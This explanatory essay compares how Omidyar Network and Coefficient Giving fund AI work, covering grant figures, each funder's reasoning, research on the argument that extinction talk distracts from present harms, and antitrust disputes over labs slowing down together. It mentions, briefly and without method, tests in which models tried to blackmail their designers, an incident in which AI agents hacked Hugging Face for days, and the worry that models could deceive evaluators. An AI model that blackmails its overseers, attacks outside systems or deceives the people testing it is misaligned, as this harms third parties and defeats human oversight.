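# How Omidyar Network differs from AI-safety funders such as Open Philanthropy

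## The two funders and what they pay for

Omidyar Network and Coefficient Giving are American philanthropies that give away technology fortunes, and both fund work on artificial intelligence. Omidyar Network's money comes from Pierre Omidyar, the founder of eBay, and his wife Pam. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, mainly spends the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna.

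Omidyar Network's AI grants go to unions, consumer advocates, policy institutes and academics, many of whom want the public to have more say over how companies build and use the technology. Coefficient Giving pays mostly for research, training and new organizations meant to keep advanced AI from causing a catastrophe, and no other donor spends nearly as much on that.

An existential risk is a danger that could kill everyone or permanently ruin humanity's prospects. People who worry about existential risk from AI usually mean systems that escape human control or help somebody build a biological weapon. Much of the research on loss of control is called alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue what people intend and finding ways to check that it does. Coefficient Giving and like-minded donors are existential-risk funders because their AI money goes first to preventing catastrophe.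 They support many of the researchers and advocates who make up the AI safety community.

Present-day harms are those AI already causes, including discrimination in lending or hiring, deepfakes (convincing fake images, audio or video of real people), lost work, privacy violations and injury to children. When Omidyar Network announced its first large AI fund, Axios described the fund as prioritizing immediate risks over existential ones in *Philanthropists offer $30M for more inclusive AI*.

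### Omidyar Network

Omidyar Network, which the Omidyars founded in 2004, has two legal arms that it calls "checkbooks" in *How We Invest*. One is a charitable foundation that makes grants to nonprofits. The other is a limited liability company that can buy stakes in startups and fund 501(c)(4) groups, which are nonprofits that US tax law lets lobby much more freely than charities.

Omidyar Network's two arms had committed $1.94 billion from its founding to October 2025, according to Pluribus News' *Omidyar Network funding pro-regulation groups to counter Big Tech lobbying*. Nonprofits had received $1.12 billion and companies $739 million. Those amounts add up to about $1.86 billion, so the total must include some other spending. Omidyar Network still publishes the same rounded figures, and the total is probably somewhat higher by now.

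Much of that money had nothing to do with AI. For more than ten years, one initiative inside the firm worked on governance and citizen engagement around the world. *On Trust and Transparency*, which dates from when the initiative became a separate organization called Luminate, reports that it gave more than $300 million to over 200 organizations in 18 countries. In 2024 Omidyar Network narrowed its focus to what it calls "technology's role in society". It works mainly in the United States and does not accept unsolicited proposals. Its *Who We Are* rules out, among other things, funding the use of technology in health, education or climate work, which it used to support, and paying for nonprofits to adopt digital tools. A good deal of its recent money has gone to California, where Pluribus News counted more than $10 million over about 18 months for advocacy groups, researchers and private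 companies.

In December 2023, a little before the narrowing, Omidyar Network (2023) announced an "initial" $30 million for generative AI, which produces text, images and other media. The money was meant to bring more kinds of people into the development and governance of AI, promote competition and alternatives to the dominant companies, and help workers share in the gains. Humane Intelligence, for instance, received money to expand its testing of AI systems, including exercises in which outsiders try to make a model misbehave. The Collective Intelligence Project was to run "Alignment Assemblies", public forums on how society should govern AI. ("Alignment" here refers to the public's wishes, a wider use than the technical one.) The plan also included investments in venture capital funds that back companies using generative AI for medical diagnosis, chip design and electric car batteries.

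A much larger sum followed in October 2025, when ten foundations launched Humanity AI, a five-year, $500 million initiative that Omidyar Network co-chairs. Most of the money comes from the other members, which include the Ford, MacArthur, Mozilla and Packard foundations. According to Mellon Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500M to Build a People-Centered Future for AI* (2025), each member makes its own grants in at least one of five areas (democracy, education, culture, labor and security), and a pooled fund makes others on behalf of the group.

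Humanity AI, the pooled fund, has committed money slowly relative to its headline total. In its first announcement, it set aside $8 million for a first group of organizations and $10 million for an open competition (Omidyar Network, *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants*, 2026). AI Now, a policy research institute, and TechEquity, which campaigns over the economic harms of the technology industry, were among the recipients of $500,000 each. The competition opened in September, with the fund now under executive director Beth Goldberg. It invited proposals from community groups, especially those that had never thought of AI as their business (Humanity AI, 2026).

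In March 2026, Omidyar Network (2026) named Michele Jawando chief executive. She replaced Mike Kubzansky, who had held the post since 2018 and was leaving to start an organization that would steer AI investment toward the public good. Jawando is a civil rights lawyer who worked in Congress, at the Center for American Progress and at Google before joining Omidyar Network in 2021. In an Associated Press profile, carried by Action News Jax as *A civil rights lawyer will lead the billionaire eBay founder's philanthropy* (2026), Kubzansky credits her with drawing in foundations that had done little on AI before, such as Doris Duke and Lumina. The Associated Press discloses that Omidyar Network helps pay for its AI coverage.

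For individual grants the best record is the foundation's own tax filing. Omidyar Network Fund's *Return of Private Foundation* for 2024 lists $38.06 million in grants paid, on all subjects. Among them are:

- $150,000 for AI Now, whose research deals with oversight of AI and the concentration of power in the industry;
- $250,000 for the Technology Institute of the AFL-CIO, the largest federation of American unions, which takes workers' experiences of AI to Congress and state legislatures;
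- $275,000 for the Rochester Institute of Technology, to develop usable tools for identifying deepfakes and limiting their damage.

The filing also lists $250,000 for EleutherAI, a nonprofit research lab, in two payments, and $120,000 for an Aspen Institute project titled "Beyond EA". "EA" presumably stands for effective altruism, a movement devoted to doing the most good per dollar. Coefficient Giving helps fund the movement's programs and events.

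AI was still a small part of the list in 2024. Entries that mention it in the recipient's name or the grant's purpose total $3 million to $4 million, about a tenth of the list's total. This undercounts AI spending, because the filing describes some relevant grants only as general support and omits anything the company arm spent. But several of the largest grants plainly belong to older interests, such as $1.1 million for a coalition on worker power in California and $1.25 million for economic research at the Santa Fe Institute.

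### Coefficient Giving

Coefficient Giving began as a project inside GiveWell, a nonprofit that looks for charities with strong evidence of saving or improving lives at low cost. Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld founded GiveWell in 2007, and the project grew out of GiveWell's partnership with Good Ventures, the foundation that Tuna and Moskovitz started in 2011. The project later became independent under the name Open Philanthropy, but GiveWell still describes the two organizations as longtime partners. Coefficient Giving made the pledge described in GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026).

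Because of that history, AI is only one of more than a dozen causes it funds. The others include malaria, lead poisoning, housing policy and the treatment of farm animals. By the time it changed its name, Coefficient Giving (2025) had helped Tuna and Moskovitz give away more than $4 billion, and it dates its support for AI safety to 2015, seven years before ChatGPT. It adopted the new name because it wanted to advise more donors. It directed over $100 million from donors other than Tuna and Moskovitz in 2024, and more than twice that in 2025.

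Coefficient Giving's AI spending has grown quickly. In a September 2026 update, *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, it reported commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expected to pass $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone. These figures cover technical safety research, security and "fieldbuilding", which means recruiting and training people and setting up organizations where they can work. It is moving quickly partly because it believes AI powerful enough to transform society may arrive within a few years.

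Other counts of the same giving differ. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest from a platform that also makes grants in the field, counts $409 million across 232 grants for 2025. Its total covers the published grants of two Coefficient Giving funds, one for AI and one for global catastrophic risks in general, so it may include some money that has little to do with AI. The public database also changes as staff add old grants or correct their dates, and it omits some of the largest awards. Coefficient Giving's own series is a better guide to year-to-year growth because it counts the same kinds of work each time.

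Its grants vary widely in size. In the list that the organization published under its old name, Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, there are:

- $2,995,207 in general support for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute;
- $5,423,018 for the AI Governance Initiative at the University of Oxford;
- $2,320,000 for Global Shield, which lobbies governments to prepare for global catastrophes.

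The same list has much smaller items, such as $20,000 in prizes for a programming contest on AI safety.

Coefficient Giving's 2026 grants are much larger. Resolution, a new organization led by Geoffrey Irving, received $160 million for alignment research, the largest AI safety grant Coefficient Giving has ever made. Redwood Research will receive more than $70 million over two years. It is known for its work on "AI control", which means safeguards meant to work even if a model tries to get around them. Its chief scientist also helped investigate an incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Epoch AI, which collects data on AI progress, has a renewal of $68 million over three years. Coefficient Giving says that most of the grants above $20 million it has ever made for catastrophic risks date from 2026.

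Other existential-risk funders are smaller. Longview Philanthropy, which mainly advises wealthy donors, directed about $60 million to AI work in 2025, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, long financed by the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, distributed about $35 million that year, by Manifund's figures. Moskovitz joined Tallinn in funding the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2026, so the funders' money is not wholly separate.

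Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, expects new AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, as Stan (2026) reported in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*. His projection covers philanthropy as a whole and depends on Anthropic and OpenAI selling shares to the public.

### How the sums compare

Comparing Coefficient Giving's $1 billion with Omidyar Network's $30 million or Humanity AI's $500 million does not work very well, because the sums measure different things.

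| Amount | Who gives it | Period | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| $30 million | Omidyar Network | Several years, from December 2023 | Initial portfolio of grants and investments in generative AI |
| $38 million | Omidyar Network's foundation | 2024 | Grants paid, all subjects |
| $500 million | Ten foundations together | Five years, from October 2025 | Pledges to Humanity AI |
| $168 million | Coefficient Giving | 2024 | Commitments to AI safety, security and fieldbuilding |
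| $351 million | Coefficient Giving | 2025 | The same |
| Over $1 billion | Coefficient Giving | 2026 (expected) | The same |

The fairest available comparison is for 2024, when Coefficient Giving committed over four times as much to AI safety as Omidyar Network's foundation paid out for all causes, and roughly forty or more times the foundation's identifiable payments for AI. The comparison is rough because commitments aren't the same as payments, and because including spending by Omidyar Network's company arm would narrow the gap by an unknown amount.

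Spread evenly, Humanity AI's $500 million over five years is $100 million a year from ten foundations, less than a third of what Coefficient Giving alone committed in 2025. If the ten gave equal shares, which is unlikely given how much they differ in wealth, Omidyar Network would put in $10 million a year. Adding that to its other AI giving could count the same money twice, because members carry out much of the initiative through their own grants. Coefficient Giving's annual totals can also mislead, because a grant such as Epoch AI's counts in the year of the decision but pays for work over the following three years.

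Omidyar Network's grants are also smaller on average. Its average investment in 2023 and 2024 was $205,000. Coefficient Giving's average grant in 2025 was about $1.8 million, calculated by dividing Manifund's total for the funder by the number of grants, although a few very large awards probably pull that average up.

Part of the dollar gap comes from what each funder pays for. Alignment researchers need computing power, and the nonprofits that employ them compete with AI companies for staff. Coefficient Giving encourages its grantees to budget for both. A policy advocate in Sacramento costs far less, so the gap overstates the difference in how many people each funder can support. It is also a poor measure of political influence. Omidyar Network compares itself with the industry it wants to regulate. Anamitra Deb, who runs its programs and policy work, told Pluribus News that its money amounted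 to "tiny drops in the bucket" beside what technology companies can spend.

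## What each funder thinks philanthropy should do about AI

### Omidyar Network's argument

Omidyar Network sees the technology industry's power as the main obstacle to AI that serves the public. Its *Unpacking our new mission* (2024) argues that corporations and their investors hold most of the power over technology. On this view, a few companies decide what AI is for, and they answer first to shareholders rather than to the workers, borrowers and patients whose lives AI changes.

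Mike Kubzansky, then chief executive, made the fullest version of this case in the Stanford Social Innovation Review (2023). He argues that digital technology developed when American policymakers put free markets first, so they left it mostly alone. Venture capitalists rewarded startups for growing fast enough to dominate a market, regardless of the harm to others. By August 2022 the five largest technology companies were worth almost $8.5 trillion, which Kubzansky compares with the economies of Germany and Japan. The comparison isn't like-for-like, since GDP counts one year's output and market value reflects all the profits investors expect. He also puts the companies' lobbying in the United States at roughly $69 million a year, which matters more to his argument because the money goes toward influencing the people who would write the rules.

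Law trails the technology, so governments deal with harms only after they have spread. Social media is the usual example. School districts began suing the platforms over children's mental health in 2023, when teenagers had been using them for well over a decade. Omidyar Network feared that AI would leave even less time. In September 2023, its position paper *Bending Generative AI's Trajectory Toward a Responsible Tech Future* said society had two to three years before models became too sophisticated and too embedded "to track, manage, audit, or inspect". Those three years have passed and outside researchers still test AI systems, so the paper was too pessimistic on that point. In *Bonus*, a recorded conference talk, Deb (2025) said society had three to five years to make its main choices about the technology.

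If companies have too much power and the law is late, the remedies are ways of making companies answer to other people. The position paper groups them under three principles:

- **Inclusive participation and connection.** People with varied experience should help design, deploy and monitor AI. The paper opposes leaving decisions to a few, "whether corporations, governments, or the wealthy", a list that takes in its own founders. It also worries that AI could deepen loneliness.
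- **Augmented human capability.** AI should help people do more and better work without wholesale replacement of jobs or human judgment, and workers should share in the productivity gains.
- **Regulation and innovation.** Good rules can help a technology develop. The paper cites nuclear power and biomedicine as complex fields that governments learned to regulate, and it calls for liability, public alternatives to commercial AI, and redress for people AI has harmed.

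Liability gives a company a financial reason to prevent harm. Audits let outsiders find out whether a system discriminates or fails. Kubzansky dismisses developers' claim that they can't readily share how their models make decisions, and points to the online database where public companies must file their accounts. The analogy is limited because a company knows its own revenue, whereas AI developers admit they don't fully understand how their models work internally. They could still disclose their training data, test results and accidents.

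Other remedies address the concentration of power itself. Omidyar Network supports antitrust enforcement against monopolies that obstruct rivals, and it helps smaller technology companies explain to policymakers how such behavior hurts them. Public and open-source systems would give people alternatives to the monopolies, though Kubzansky accepts that anyone can take open code and use it for harm. Omidyar Network also supports worker voice and wider participation because it believes different people would make different choices. It expects that changing who builds, finances and governs technology would improve the rest of the system too.

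The position paper says society must steer AI away from "both current and extreme harms", and gives examples from biased automated decisions to bioweapons. It proposes the same tools for all of them. Developers that must admit auditors and pay for damage have a reason to guard against both unfair loan decisions and help with making pathogens. But liability works less well for the worst cases, because no company could pay for the damage from a pandemic. The paper also doesn't discuss AI systems escaping human control.

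That autumn Omidyar Network had the communications firm FGS Global run focus groups to help it choose projects. Axios reported that the groups wanted immediate harms such as racial bias, deepfakes and threats to intellectual property to come before existential risk. Focus groups are guided conversations among a handful of people, so they can show which examples trouble participants and what words they use. They can't show how common a view is in the wider population or how likely a catastrophe is. The groups' preferences still carry some weight for a funder that wants the public to have more say over AI.

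Later research for Omidyar Network complicates the 2023 ranking. For *How do we make the case for digital technology* (2025), FGS Global held four focus groups, interviewed nine industry leaders and surveyed 1,600 workers, half of them from union households. Few people in the groups and interviews expected technology to become autonomous soon. But when the surveyed workers chose up to three worries from a list of eleven, AI developing "beyond the control of humans" was third in a chart that seems to run from most to least common. Unpaid use of creative work, deepfakes and bias, which led in 2023, were eighth, ninth and tenth. The differences are small, since no worry drew more than a quarter of either union or non-union workers, but the survey gives little reason to think that the public as a whole shares the focus groups' order.

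### The existential-risk funders' argument

Coefficient Giving's approach starts from how much AI could change, and how soon. Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far*, which program officer Luke Muehlhauser wrote in 2020, defines "transformative AI" as software with at least as profound an impact on the world's course as the Industrial Revolution. In 2016 the organization put the chance of such AI by 2036 at 10% or more, which felt bold at the time. In a September 2026 update, the head of Coefficient Giving's AI safety grantmaking expected it sooner, citing coding agents, AI companies' revenue growth and their own daily use of the systems. According to the update, the timing is uncertain, but most of the work would be worth doing even if transformative AI took much longer.

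*Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, a 2025 essay by Berger and Oehlsen, two of the organization's leaders, describes several ways AI could lead to irreversible harm. Someone could use AI to design a pathogen, or a government could use it to make its rule permanent. People could lose control of AI agents after handing them important decisions. Military technology could also change so fast that countries stumble into war.

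Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025) explains how people could lose control of AI. Developers can't yet make models follow their instructions reliably, so a model might acquire goals that its makers never intended. The paper calls the reasons to expect such goals "plausible (but not conclusive)". If companies and governments then gave the model important work, it could be in a strong position to pursue those goals. Tests would no longer catch the problem once the model could recognize them or deceive the people checking it. AI that matched human researchers could also help build more capable AI, for which today's safety methods might fail.

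Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) recounts artificial tests in which models tried to blackmail their designers. Such tests show that a model can behave this way, but not how often it would in ordinary use. The Hugging Face attack in July 2026 is stronger evidence of danger because the agents kept it up for days against a real company, though it was still very far from a catastrophe. The case for acting before the evidence is conclusive is that extinction would be irreversible, whereas a court can compensate someone whom a hiring program wrongly rejected, and a legislature can fix the law for the next applicant.

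Few others pay to prevent this, the argument continues. Safety work benefits everybody, so a company that pays for it captures only a small part of the value. Governments have done little compared with what they do elsewhere. Aviation has accident investigators and finance has deposit insurance, while AI had nothing similar until recently, according to Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind*, a 2026 call for people to start new safety organizations. (Deb makes nearly the same complaint about digital technology, using cars and seat belts.)

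Coefficient Giving also estimated in 2025 that philanthropists gave $9 billion to $15 billion to limiting climate change in 2023, about 20 times what they gave to AI safety in 2024. That implies roughly $450 million to $750 million for AI safety, less than Coefficient Giving alone expects to commit in 2026. AI safety is therefore less short of money than it was. The shortage may now be of staff to judge proposals, without whom the money goes unspent. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post for Coefficient Giving's AI teams, predicts that each new hire would move more than $30 million in the first year. There are also too few proposals. According to *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*, perhaps most useful activities have no significant project behind them.

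Coefficient Giving concludes that an extra dollar does more good in AI safety than almost anywhere else. In 2025 it told prospective donors that it could usually find them grants two to five times as cost-effective as the next ones its main funder, Good Ventures, would make. One reason is that outside donors can support groups that Good Ventures won't, including some conservative ones. Another is that policy groups gain credibility from having several backers. The estimate comes from the organization's own appeal for money, so it deserves some caution.

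### How the cost-effectiveness test works

Coefficient Giving compares causes by how many people a problem affects and how badly (importance), how little attention it gets (neglectedness), and whether more money would lead to progress (tractability). Its *Strategic Cause Selection* gives the example of cancer, which kills roughly eight times as many people as tuberculosis but receives about 100 times as much research money, or some twelve times as much per death. All else equal, a donor should look at tuberculosis first. Over the past decade, Coefficient Giving has put more weight on importance and somewhat less on tractability, which it found hard to predict. That change favors AI safety, where the stakes are enormous and nobody knows how well the money works.

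The test can favor AI safety, but it can easily favor something else. To take an example with invented numbers, suppose a donor with $10 million has two proposals.

One is a campaign for a law against discrimination by hiring software. The law would do as much good as saving 1,000 lives, and the grant would raise its chance of passing by 20 percentage points. The grant's expected value is the benefit multiplied by the added chance of getting it, which is 0.2 × 1,000, or 200 lives.

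The other is research to prevent an AI catastrophe that would kill all 8 billion people. The grant would remove one millionth of the risk. If the risk is 10%, the expected value is 0.1 × 8 billion × 0.000001, or 800 lives.

| Assumed risk of catastrophe | Safety research | Hiring law |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 800 lives | 200 lives |
| 2.5% | 200 lives | 200 lives |
| 1% | 80 lives | 200 lives |

A donor who thinks the risk is 10% should fund the research, and one who thinks it is 1% should fund the campaign. In this calculation, importance is the 8 billion lives multiplied by the probability of losing them. Neglectedness and tractability determine the one-millionth fraction, which would be smaller if other donors had already funded the best projects or if researchers had no promising methods. At one ten-millionth, the research would save only 80 lives in expectation, even with a 10% risk. Nobody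 can measure that fraction, so a donor can accept a high probability of catastrophe and still reasonably doubt the grant.

The sum also leaves out everyone not yet born. In 2020 Open Philanthropy based its AI work partly on longtermism, the view that protecting future generations is among the most important things people can do. If the sum includes all the future lives that extinction would prevent, safety research has the higher expected value even when the risk is tiny. Some people distrust this method because a large enough number of future lives can outweigh almost any doubt about the probability of extinction.

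A grant may also do harm. In a hypothetical case from Open Philanthropy, a $1 million grant has a 40% chance of producing 100 units of benefit and otherwise does nothing, so its expected value is 40 units. Adding a 20% chance of 100 units of damage lowers that value to 20. Muehlhauser thought this risk of harm was common in AI policy. Stricter rules in the United States and Europe might reduce the danger from AI, or they might push development toward countries with lower standards.

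*Evaluation frameworks*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises the further objection that many people over-apply the test. Donors generally choose between particular projects, and a project can be poor even when its cause scores well overall.

### How the arguments turn into grants

Omidyar Network looks for groups whose members have a stake in how companies use AI. Deb says its partners' successes include a New York law on AI-generated images of models' bodies, which the Model Alliance, a fashion workers' group, won, and a set of state rules on how online services treat children. Deb calls AI and online safety rules for young people a "Trojan horse" because companies that change their default settings for young people often change them for everybody.

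Omidyar Network also uses its investments, because it wants investors to play a larger part in governing technology's biggest risks. It bought a small stake in Anthropic, a leading AI developer, alongside the Ford and Nathan Cummings foundations, according to ImpactAlpha's *Impact investors seek to assert human agency over the future of AI*. A small shareholder is unlikely to have much influence over the company.

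Coefficient Giving looks for people who can find out what AI systems might do or can make them safer. In 2020, unsure which policies would help, it paid mainly for research, training and expert advice, including at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Muehlhauser took some inspiration from the Carnegie and MacArthur foundations, which paid for work in 1991 that helped persuade Congress to secure the former Soviet Union's nuclear weapons. Later grants supported Cybench, a test of models' hacking ability that evaluators use before a model's release. More recently, 12 days after the first conversation, Coefficient Giving approved $10 million to help Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician, set up an institute to encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety.

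Berger and Oehlsen want governments to act on catastrophic risks, and by 2025 they were naming specific safety bills they found valuable. But they often consider proposed rules on smaller harms too restrictive. They are also typically skeptical of regulation that would not reduce the worst risks, which includes much of what Omidyar Network's grantees campaign for.

The two funders also recognize success differently. A signed bill is easy to see, but it may do little if nobody enforces it. Omidyar Network looks at less tangible changes as well. *Philanthropy as Risk Capital* (Sabarre, Bennett and Chavez-Varela, 2025), which draws on interviews and other consultations with 29 people outside the organization, emphasizes both trust between funders and grantees and the stories people tell about technology.

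A lower risk of catastrophe is much harder to observe. If no catastrophe happens, nobody can tell whether a grant helped prevent it. Coefficient Giving therefore points to intermediate results, such as government institutes adopting its grantees' tests. MATS, a research training program it supports, reports that 80% of its alumni go on to work in AI safety and security. *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) reports that OpenAI called on Redwood Research after the Hugging Face attack. These are reasonable signs that the work is useful to somebody, but they don't show how much safer it has made anyone.

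Both funders say they can tolerate failure. Existential-risk funders call this "hits-based giving", accepting that most grants may achieve little if a few achieve a great deal. Deb describes philanthropy as risk capital and says the worst outcome is a well-intentioned group failing to achieve its goal. Open Philanthropy's way of calculating a grant's value allows for a worse outcome, in which the group wins a policy that makes a catastrophe more likely.

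## Where the two sides disagree, and what the evidence shows

In its position paper, Omidyar Network says it wants society to prevent extreme harms from AI as well as current ones. Some critics of the AI safety community who share Omidyar Network's outlook go further and would like to hear much less about extreme harms.

### Does talk of extinction draw attention from present-day harms?

A 2023 editorial in *Nature*, "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", called "fearmongering narratives" about existential risk unconstructive (quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, a 2024 reply). In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) call this the "Distraction Argument", which holds that money, talent and attention are finite, so whatever goes to unlikely catastrophes can't go to harms that already fall hardest on marginalized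 people.

The post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* on LessWrong, a forum popular in the AI safety community, argues that concern about one AI danger usually increases concern about others. Someone who starts to distrust AI companies over one danger may be quicker to believe in the next.

The post relies on *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), which tested the charge on the public. The study ran three experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Depending on their group, participants saw five news headlines with short summaries about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. A control group saw none. ChatGPT had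 rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in subject but not in tone.

Depending on the experiment, participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how much they would matter. The existential headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. If these headlines also distracted people from immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen. The table shows their effect on those ratings.

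| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | First | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Under 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause them | Third | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | Second | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
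| Impact | Second | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, and the adjustment allows for the study's many comparisons. Researchers usually want a p-value below 0.05. The only rating that fell was in the second experiment, where people who had read about extinction thought immediate harms would matter somewhat less. The result just missed that cutoff, and the larger third experiment didn't reproduce it.

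That is fairly good evidence against distraction in the short run. But participants saw five headlines once, which is very different from years of news coverage. They could also raise one rating without lowering another, while a foundation with a fixed budget can't spend more on one cause without spending less on others.

Talking about extinction also seems to be a poor way to mobilize people. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 respondents and found that jobs and children had the most potential to mobilize them, while existential risk came last in every demographic group. Because existential risk motivates people so little, it probably hasn't crowded out other AI concerns in the public's mind. Existential-risk funders who want more public pressure on AI companies might do better to talk about children.

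Roytburg and Miller examined 6,442 papers on AI safety or AI ethics from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. Ethics research deals mostly with present-day harms such as bias. They sorted papers and authors by the terms each field uses, then mapped who had written with whom. About 83% of collaborations were within one field. When they paired each safety researcher with each ethics researcher, five co-authorship links connected 16.9% of the pairs, compared with 21.5% when they shuffled the field labels at random.

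The fields are less separate than the 83% suggests. Of the authors with at least two papers in the collection, 51% used terms from both fields. Roytburg and Miller also stress that the best-connected 1% of authors sit on 58% of the shortest chains between the fields, but the share was still 53% with random labels, so most of that concentration has little to do with safety or ethics. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), which analyzed 3,555 papers, found that researchers in both fields worry about transparency, reproducibility and weak governance.

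None of this shows that one field took researchers from the other. The collection has almost as many papers purely on safety (2,874) as purely on ethics (2,959), which makes it hard to argue that safety severely held back ethics, though ethics might have grown faster without it.

Whether AI-safety grants take money from other causes depends on where that money would otherwise have gone. If Coefficient Giving stopped funding AI safety, it would more likely spend the money on malaria or farm animals than on a campaign against biased hiring software. A foundation that already pays for civil rights work and then adds AI safety is a better example of the trade-off critics have in mind.

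The critics' charge may be most plausible for lawmakers' time, because a legislature can pass only so many AI bills in a session. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, agrees that Hoes and Gilardi's result leaves open the question of regulators' attention. It cites an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible. One test would be to count hearings and bills on discrimination and deepfakes before and after May 2023, when AI scientists and executives signed a widely reported statement on the risk of extinction. If the counts fell only in jurisdictions where lawmakers took up extinction risk, that would support the critics.

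### Does more competition make AI safer?

Omidyar Network backs antitrust enforcement partly because it thinks monopolies can make consumers less safe as well as limit their choice. It funds groups pushing for new competition laws in Washington, the states and Europe. The reasoning is that companies take more care when customers can leave, and that regulators can be firmer with a company the country could do without. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify, give customers another alternative if they want to leave.

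The opposing worry is that companies will race to release models. Suppose two companies would both like to test a new model for three more months. If only one does, it may lose customers, so both release early. More competitors make this worse. Open-weight models add a different problem, because users can remove the safeguards and the developer can't recall downloaded copies.

Many people who fear races between AI developers also fear concentrated power. Berger and Oehlsen of Coefficient Giving list a government using AI to make its rule permanent as one way AI could do irreversible harm. A single developer far ahead of its rivals would have time to be careful, but its leaders might have power that nobody could check. So the safety community has its own reasons to want several strong developers, even though they could race each other.

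In November 2026, OpenAI tried to combine support for competition with limits on AI. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman write that competition drives progress and "helps prevent a concentration of power", but they also want limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. Under their proposal, labs would agree on those limits and would need safeguards in place before each increase in capability (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). Labs could then compete below the limits.

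Such a limit needs a measure, and a week earlier OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested perplexity, according to *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means that the model's uncertainty about the next word is, on average, equivalent to a choice among ten equally likely words. Better models have lower perplexity, so a cap on capability would be a minimum perplexity.

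The agreement might also be illegal. American antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to restrain trade, and a promise to hold back a better product closely resembles that. Good intentions may not be a defense. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe work. The Supreme Court rejected this argument because antitrust law is based on the assumption that competition is good.

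On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging the industry to slow down together, and the leaders of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Within a week, four subscribers to the companies' chatbots filed a proposed class action that calls this an illegal deal, according to Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. They argue that slower progress makes their subscriptions worth less. Fear of extinction appears on both sides of the case, since the subscribers' lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, also argues that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements among for-profit companies control its safety.

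Amodei had foreseen the antitrust problem and asked the government for a "narrow waiver" for some safety conversations. Altman said publicly that OpenAI didn't need to wait for one. But OpenAI had asked members of Congress whether a coordinated slowdown would be legal, according to Abdullahi (2026) in *OpenAI Says AI Safety Coordination Could Collide With Antitrust Law*.

Competition lawyers disagree about how much antitrust protection the labs need. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Evan Miller argues that the labs have more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests, through several existing routes that offer different degrees of protection and oversight. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's main business lobby, asked contributors to its forum *AI & Antitrust* (2026) whether existing law can already distinguish genuine, narrow safety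 cooperation from collusion.

Much depends on what the labs agree to do. In September, OpenAI called for common measurements and incident reporting in *Building standards for the next phase of AI*. Companies can share test methods and accident reports while competing on everything they sell. A shared limit on capability is much harder to defend because it restricts the product itself.

*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse" and suggests other ways to structure safety talks. Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for regulation and an exemption together, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. The Trump administration called the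 request "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep rivals out (Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*).

Congress could set the limit itself. The subscribers suing the labs don't object to companies asking for regulation, and a law wouldn't conflict with Omidyar Network's principle that corporations shouldn't make such decisions alone. It would also require every lab in the country to slow down at once, which is the benefit existential-risk funders care about. However, President Trump has rejected calls for regulation, and developers abroad could carry on.

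Labs could provide useful evidence on the wider dispute by publishing when they began and finished safety tests for each model. If tests get shorter whenever a rival is about to release something, competition is weakening safeguards. The case for letting a few firms dominate gets weaker if companies with a comfortable lead test no longer than the rest.

### Who should set priorities?

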